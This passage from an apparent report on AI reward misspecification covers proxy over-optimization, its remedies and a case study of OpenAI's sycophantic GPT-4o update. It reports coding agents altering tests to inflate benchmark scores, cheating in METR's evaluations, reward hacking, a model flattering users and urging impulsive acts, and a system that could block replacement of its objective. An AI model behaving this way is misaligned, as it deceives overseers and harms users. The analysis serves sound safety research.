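The bound depends heavily on its assumptions. The least realistic is that the value of one outcome can't be used to predict the value of any other. A person who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday, so a system that learns of the first objection can infer the second. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that the bound stays large, but in their calculation they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If the group contains every outcome in which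 the power stays on, a capable agent can almost certainly achieve at least one of them, so $p$ is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

The proof also assumes that what the designer values is unrelated to which outcomes are achievable, and that she cannot tailor the objective to the particular environment, which real designers routinely do. Nor does any training process produce a perfect optimizer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that limited data, limited models and imperfect training each leave a system short of the best score.

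The bound is therefore weak evidence about the systems that developers train today. It does show that a safe fixed objective would have to rely on values that generalize from one outcome to many others. It also helps explain why a failure might appear only in capable systems. An untrained robot falls over and does no further damage, but a highly capable one with an arbitrary goal could change the world to achieve that goal.

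### Recognising the pattern

The retraining test described earlier points to this origin if an independent measure of quality rises and then falls as optimization increases, while the proxy score keeps rising. If quality was poor even under weak optimization, another origin is more likely.

In the medical rubric study, judges who did not use the rubrics preferred the original model's answers. This is consistent with over-optimization, but a single before-and-after comparison cannot show whether quality rose before it fell.

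Even a full curve can be misleading. A plateau may mean that the proxy has stopped tracking quality, or only that the system has reached the limit of what it can do. A sudden failure in larger models may not show up in a curve from small ones. If a team repeatedly uses its independent measure to choose the best version of a system, it gradually optimizes for that measure too.

Frontier models have made independent measurement harder. Marklund and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of coding agents that modified software tests to improve their benchmark results. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was longer when it counted cheating as success than when it counted cheating as failure.

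METR's finding shows that evaluators can no longer assume a benchmark score is an independent check, though it does not show that further training made the model worse at real work. An investigator who used such scores to measure true quality could see steady improvement where honest performance had stalled. She should read a sample of the runs and report the results under both ways of scoring.

### Stopping early

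The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing before true quality falls. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy with even a tiny amount of information about the designer's preferences can outperform an uninformed policy if optimization is weak enough. They do not say how weak that is, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point the proxy will fail.

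The experiments by Gao and colleagues are a partial exception. Their curves predicted the peak for reward models of different sizes, but only because the researchers had the true score to fit the curves to. A developer who must rely on human judges can do something similar with a small sample, at some cost and with less precision.

When the peak is uncertain, it is better to stop too early than too late. Suppose a developer believes that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ and stops at $d = 5$. If $b$ is really 0.2, the true score at that point is zero, so the optimization has achieved nothing. Stopping at $d = 2.5$ would have given her the best possible score if $b = 0.2$. If $b = 0.1$, she would have missed some improvement that the proxy could have delivered safely, but still reached 75% of the best possible score.

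### Staying close to a trusted starting point

Developers usually add a KL penalty to discourage a model from drifting away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from that starting point, the penalty gave no better true score than stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

With heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty may offer no protection at all. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the trained model gives it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is then only about

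$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} \approx 0.09$$

If a model learns to give one particular answer 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly gives that answer 10,000 points, the average score rises by 100 even if the other 99% of answers don't improve. The penalty for diverging from the original model is negligible. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, some policies achieve arbitrarily high scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, but have no more true value than it does.

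They don't claim that training will necessarily find such a policy. When they searched for high-scoring strings of text in a real reward model, the results were so improbable under the original model that using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Developers can also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail but distorts the objective when the true value has a heavy tail as well. A trading system with a capped reward would get the same reward for losing a million dollars as for losing a billion.

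Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in 2016. A quantilizer takes actions from a trusted source, such as what people usually do, and picks at random from the top 1%, or some other fraction $q$, by proxy score, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring action. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the source. If people's usual actions cause a disaster one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000, however bad the proxy is.

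Unlike most guarantees, that one doesn't depend on the proxy's errors. But a quantilizer can't select an action that its source would never take, and the small risks add up if it acts many times. With heavy-tailed errors, making $q$ very small brings the average quality back to that of the source, by the same theorem as before.

Designers can also restrict a system's effects instead of its actions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, gains in a suitable proxy are real gains. The recommender system could then raise revenue only in ways that did not reduce diversity or well-being. But the designers would need a way to hold steady a large set of attributes that they may not have listed, and the system would have to forgo worthwhile trade-offs.

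### Using several proxies or the worst plausible one

A developer can train several reward models and optimize either the lowest of their scores or their average score, reduced when the models disagree. An answer that exploits a fault in one model then gains little unless the others share the fault. In the 2023 study by Coste and colleagues, such ensembles practically eliminated over-optimization under best-of-$n$ sampling. They also prevented it under reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty.

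But reward models trained in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all members shared some faults. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining as well as in the final stage of training. Varying the pretraining takes more compute, and an ensemble that scores conservatively will also mark down good but unusual answers.

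Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under some reference policy, such as the current system's behaviour. They train the new policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. If the true reward is among them, its improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is at least

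$$r\,m - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

$m$ is the new policy's improvement on the proxy, also in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the situations and actions the new policy produces differ from those of the reference policy. With $r = 0.9$, $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.46. If the same proxy improvement requires $\chi^2 = 10$, the bound is about −0.41, so the new policy could be worse than the reference policy.

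This method builds on earlier work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who penalized the same kind of departure while optimizing a single proxy. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than that earlier method in five simulated environments. However, their method gives no guarantee for a policy that does something really new, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward might be in situations the reference policy never visits. The designer also has to choose $r$ without observing the true reward. She loses the guarantee if she sets it too high and gives up possible improvement if she sets it too low.

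### Refreshing the proxy during training

The remaining approach is to replace the proxy before the system moves too far from the cases where the proxy was accurate. Developers periodically collect new judgements of the system's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. The new training data then includes the kind of answer that the old model scored too highly.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true score is

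$$d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

With $b = 0.1$, $d = 10$ and four stages, refreshing adds about 1.4 points. Using eight stages adds only another 0.7, but people must supply new judgements twice as many times. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. Refreshing also does not reduce the regressional errors included in $a$.

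Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how refreshing could work when a proxy can include only some attributes. The designer includes the ones that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, lets the system improve them a little, and then chooses again. In the recommender example, she would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, then stop because trading one attribute for another would no longer help.

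Each step is guaranteed to be an improvement only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she updates the proxy. If the system can destroy a lot of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off at once. The method also fails if the system can prevent her from replacing the objective.

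## Diagnosing a failure with several origins and choosing remedies

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because it flattered users. The company explained in unusual detail how it had trained, tested and launched the update. Outsiders can therefore answer the four questions more fully for this failure than for most, and more than one of the answers is partly no.

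### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it aimed to please the user. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night they tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

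OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and introduced fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

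A small example shows how that could happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval has weight $w$, the total rewards are

$$\text{Candid: } 8(1-w) + 4w = 8 - 4w \qquad \text{Flattering: } 5(1-w) + 9w = 5 + 4w$$

The flattering reply scores higher once the approval weight $w$ exceeds 37.5%. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to $w$ are harmless separately, but together they raise it to 40%, and training starts to favour flattery. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights, but they fit its remark that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

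Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, where the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

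### Applying the four questions

OpenAI's designers knew what they wanted, at least in the clearest cases. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. They may have been less sure how warm the model should be. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, points out that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. People can reasonably disagree about warmth, but hardly about whether a chatbot should urge someone to act on impulse. It is harder to decide how much weight approval should have when it conflicts with candour. A rule against sycophancy does not settle that, and OpenAI does not report whether its staff agreed about it.

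OpenAI could probably have measured flattery itself. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) notes that researchers had been studying sycophancy in language models well before the update, and within a week of the rollback OpenAI was adding tests for it. Users' long-term interests are much harder to measure. A woman who hears that her business plan is bad may press thumbs-down and be grateful a year later, but the button records only her first reaction. OpenAI admitted in its earlier statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The testers' unease also looks like tacit knowledge, since they noticed a problem they could not yet describe.

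The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI knew about the gap and left it because closing it would take too much time. OpenAI already had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of its checks before deployment. Someone may have decided against adding them, or nobody may have considered it. OpenAI gives no cost estimate and describes no such decision. It did act quickly once the harm was public, but by then, as with the health-cost algorithm, the developer had more to lose by refusing.

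Overriding the testers is weaker evidence of a known gap than it may seem. The testers had only a general suspicion, and OpenAI says it launched the model because users liked it, not to save time or money. The decision mainly shows that the company trusted users' reactions more than its testers' judgment. The missing evaluation is a different kind of fault from the misspecified reward, because it did not cause the flattery but allowed a flattering model to reach the public.

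Lambert suspects that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs, and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. That is plausible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is useful in moderation. But OpenAI had also changed the objective, and the new reward weights could have favoured flattery even under light training. Its researchers could distinguish these explanations by running the retraining test on both the old and the new mixture of rewards, but OpenAI has published only a before-and-after comparison.

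OpenAI had foreseen this type of harm clearly enough to write a rule against it, but it had no test of whether the model followed the rule. The company explains the failure partly by the limits of foresight. It says that it cannot predict every issue, that it expected the update to be fairly subtle, and that a year earlier it had not seen as many people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This explanation is partly right, since nobody seems to have predicted how the changes would combine, and OpenAI would presumably have held the update back if someone had described its behaviour in advance.

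The best-supported diagnosis is therefore that OpenAI used approval as a proxy for users' interests, which it had no good way to measure, and then failed to foresee that several changes together would give approval too much influence. The public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI knowingly left out the sycophancy test, or whether stronger optimization made the problem worse.

A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted the flattery because it keeps people using the product. In that case the reward was not misspecified. Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believe this, but he disagrees. Longer use raises OpenAI's costs, and the people he spoke to who train models' behaviour at several companies said they were not thinking about retention, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Still, a company that wanted flattery would have had little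 reason to publish a rule against it. Internal messages about why the team added the thumbs reward would be better evidence than either argument.

### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, which addresses the missing evaluation whether the company had left it out knowingly or not. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. Relying on impressions suits a value that people recognise more easily than they can define. However, OpenAI did not say who would make the decision or how strong the testers' doubts would have to be, so it could again override those doubts because the test results look good.

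Some of OpenAI's other changes fit the diagnosis less well. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try new models before launch. Users in the A/B tests had liked the sycophantic model, so volunteers may like another sycophantic model too, unless OpenAI asks them about more than their satisfaction. Letting users choose between several personalities helps with disagreements about tone, but it also lets people who enjoy flattery ask for more of it.

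Most of these promises concern how OpenAI checks a model, not what it rewards. The main exception is a plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, but people can be satisfied with flattery for years. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. As a different remedy, developers could ask someone else to judge. That person would have less reason to enjoy the flattery but would also know less about what the user needed.

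When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. This change to the reward corrects the objective as well as the checks. But the sycophancy score is now also a proxy that the model is trained to optimize, so the company needs a separate measure to confirm the improvement. The figures are OpenAI's own and do not cover the models it has released since.

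Some users found GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. A company that makes its model less flattering may therefore lose business, which gives it a reason to let the flattery return.

### Matching the remedy to the origin

Each origin has a remedy that fits it and another that seems sensible but leaves the cause in place.

| Origin | Identifying sign | Remedy that fits | Remedy that looks right but fails | Who must act |
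|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight failure | Designers who hear about the case agree on an affordable fix, and it holds under further training | Add the case, search for others like it, and make the system cautious in unfamiliar situations | More data from situations the designers had already considered | The engineers who design and test the objective |
| Disagreement or unsettled aims | Designers who judge the same case separately reach different verdicts, or change their own when the wording changes | Decide openly who chooses and by what rule, and give people time to deliberate | More labels, which measure the dispute more precisely | Someone with authority over all sides, after hearing the people affected |
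| A value the designers cannot express | Designers agree about cases, but no rule or measure reproduces their verdicts | Better measurements, a richer form of objective, learning from examples, or leaving the decision to a person | A longer list of rules | Specialists in measurement, working with the people whose judgement they want to capture |
| A known gap | A dated document describes the gap and the decision to leave it | Liability, a cheaper fix, or a reviewer who can block the release | Another warning to people who already know | Whoever controls the budget, and courts or regulators if outsiders bear the harm |
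| A proxy that fails under strong optimization | Independently measured quality rises and then falls while the score keeps rising | Stop earlier, stay close to a trusted system, or refresh the proxy | A separate patch for every exploit | The training team, with evaluators who do not use the same proxy |

The last column matters because organisations often assign the repair to whoever noticed the failure. OpenAI's testers could report that the model felt wrong, but they could not change the weight of the thumbs reward or delay the launch. Engineers at the hypothetical hospital are in a similar position if the doctors and nurses disagree about pain. They can build whatever the staff decide on, but if they choose the weight for pain themselves, they settle the dispute without telling anyone.

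### An order for several remedies

When a failure has several origins, designers should usually settle what they want, then find a way to express it, then secure the resources to implement it, and only then decide how to limit optimization. Each step depends on the one before it, which is also why the four questions come in this order.

Suppose the hospital's staff still disagree about pain, but the managers want to show progress and spend \$2 million on a system for recording how severe each patient's pain is. After a month of meetings, the doctors and nurses may decide that what matters is how quickly the pain is getting worse, which the system cannot record. If there is a 40% chance of this, buying the system first wastes \$800,000 on average. The meetings cost the same either way, so settling the dispute first is better unless having the system a month earlier would prevent more than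 \$800,000 of harm.

The team works out how to express the goal as a measure before a manager decides whether to pay for it, because she cannot judge the cost of a measure that does not exist yet. Once the team has tried two or three on a small scale, she can compare their costs and results.

Limits on optimization come last because they make a proxy safer but don't correct it. A lightly trained system still favors one side of an unresolved dispute and still fails to account for pain that nobody records. The team also needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop training, and it can build a good one only after it has decided and expressed what it wants. Limits applied too early may also hide a fault. If OpenAI had kept the reward based on thumbs ratings and trained for less time, the model might have flattered people rarely enough to pass OpenAI's tests.

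For GPT-4o, OpenAI would first have to decide how candid the model should be when users want approval. It would then need a way to distinguish support from flattery, ideally using judges other than the user. Next, it would have to run that test before every launch and accept delays when a model failed. After that, it could work out how much weight it could safely give the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and how long to train on it.

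Designers may be unable to decide what they want until they know what it costs. Nurses who would like a pain check every ten minutes, for example, may settle for every half hour once they learn the cost. Teams should therefore expect to go through the steps more than once. They should use the cost to decide openly what they want, rather than measure whatever is cheapest and later describe it as the goal.

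### When to break the order

In an emergency, developers should limit the harm before diagnosing its cause. OpenAI was right to change the system prompt and restore the old model before it understood what had gone wrong. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, so waiting for a diagnosis would have exposed many of them to further harm. OpenAI also considered the old model more balanced, and it could release the update again if the concern proved unfounded.

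A rollback is less attractive without a safe version to return to. Suppose the hospital dismissed its triage nurses when it installed the software. Switching the software off would leave nobody to decide which patients go first, so the managers would do better to keep it running and have a doctor check the waiting room every half hour. A rollback also brings back any faults that the update had fixed.

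Designers can also act before they settle a dispute if every side rejects what the system is doing now. The doctors and nurses may disagree about how much pain should count but all agree that nobody in severe pain should wait six hours. The hospital can set a limit of two hours while they argue about the rest. Similarly, if a more capable system could do something irreversible, its developers should restrict it while they decide what they want from it.

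Emergency measures tend to become permanent, because once complaints stop, the diagnosis seems less urgent. The team should set a date for the full investigation and name someone to lead it. It should also keep the withdrawn model, its training settings and a sample of its conversations. Without them, nobody can repeat the training later to find out whether the weights or the optimization caused the failure.

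### How common each origin is

Knowing how often each origin occurs would help an investigator judge which is most likely before looking at the evidence. Several studies sort AI incidents by cause, but none separates these five origins.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, classifies incidents by intent, which is the closest it comes to recording whether designers knew of a fault. Its *MIT* page lists 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 others. The intentional group includes fraud and other misuse, so it does not show how often designers knowingly accepted a fault. The database's *GMF* page lists technical causes. The most common, with 68 incidents, is generalization failure, in which a model does badly on cases unlike those it learned from. That can happen because designers overlooked the new cases or because they decided not to pay for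 more data. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes.

Studies that look beyond technical causes tend to find that organisational causes contribute to more failures than technical ones do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents, allowing several causes for each. Organisational causes contributed to 58%, the actions of users and other people to 34%, technical faults to 12% and developers' choices about a system's function to 5%. One organisational cause, "poor business ethics", includes companies that deployed systems they knew to be unsafe. A whistleblower accused a self-driving vehicle company of doing this, which could be a case of a known gap in the objective. But the same category includes selling students' data, which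 does not involve a misspecified objective.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,331 incidents involving children. It attributed 779 to how people deployed and governed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's behaviour and 59 to the handling of private data. The coders agreed only moderately on these categories, so the paper treats the results as provisional.

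The study also assigns each incident one main cause, which hides failures with several origins. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The study codes this as a reliability failure, although it notes that no person had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. The remedy would depend heavily on whether the school had overlooked the need for human confirmation or skipped it to save time.

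De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, come closer to studying objectives. They compared the AI systems in 214 workplace incidents with what workers who do the same tasks say they want. They concluded that a trait workers did not want had contributed to 179 of the incidents (84%), for example when a system made fast decisions but workers wanted explanations. They attributed the mismatches in about three quarters of the affected tasks to developers, but they inferred this by asking 197 developers what they would prefer, not by asking the people who had built the systems.

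Even if the attribution is right, a mismatch between developers and workers could come from ignorance, disagreement or cost. In one incident, Amazon software dismissed delivery drivers largely based on punctuality. An engineer said people inside Amazon thought the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". That sounds more like a mismatch they knew about than one they had overlooked, but the study's categories do not distinguish between the two.

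Many reported AI agent failures look at first like failures of foresight. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. The agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a software test that used a company's live database. However, the study labels each incident with the cause closest to the agent's decision, so the label can omit earlier causes. For example, an engineer may have known for months that the test and the live site shared a database, and put off separating them.

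The most relevant evidence on foresight comes from company filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. In 44.8% of cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. In 50%, the company disclosed it neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

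These figures measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they foresaw. Companies have to disclose only what matters to investors, so they may omit a harm they expect other people to bear. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Conversely, a company may mention a general risk without knowing about the particular fault that later causes harm.

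The result also depends on how broadly one defines a risk. Using 24 types of risk, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the company had never disclosed the relevant risk in 50% of incidents. That share fell to 42% when they used seven broad domains, and to 26% when they counted any disclosed AI harm as a match. The GPT-4o case is ambiguous in the same way, because OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy but not the combination of changes that produced it. Anyone who claims that most failures were foreseeable should therefore say how specific a warning must be to count.

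To count the origins of failures properly, a database would have to record what the designers agreed on, which measures they tried, what they declined to pay for, and how the system changed during training. Companies hold most of this information, but they report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Until companies share more, investigators have no good reason to presume that a failure came from a lack of foresight or any other single origin.
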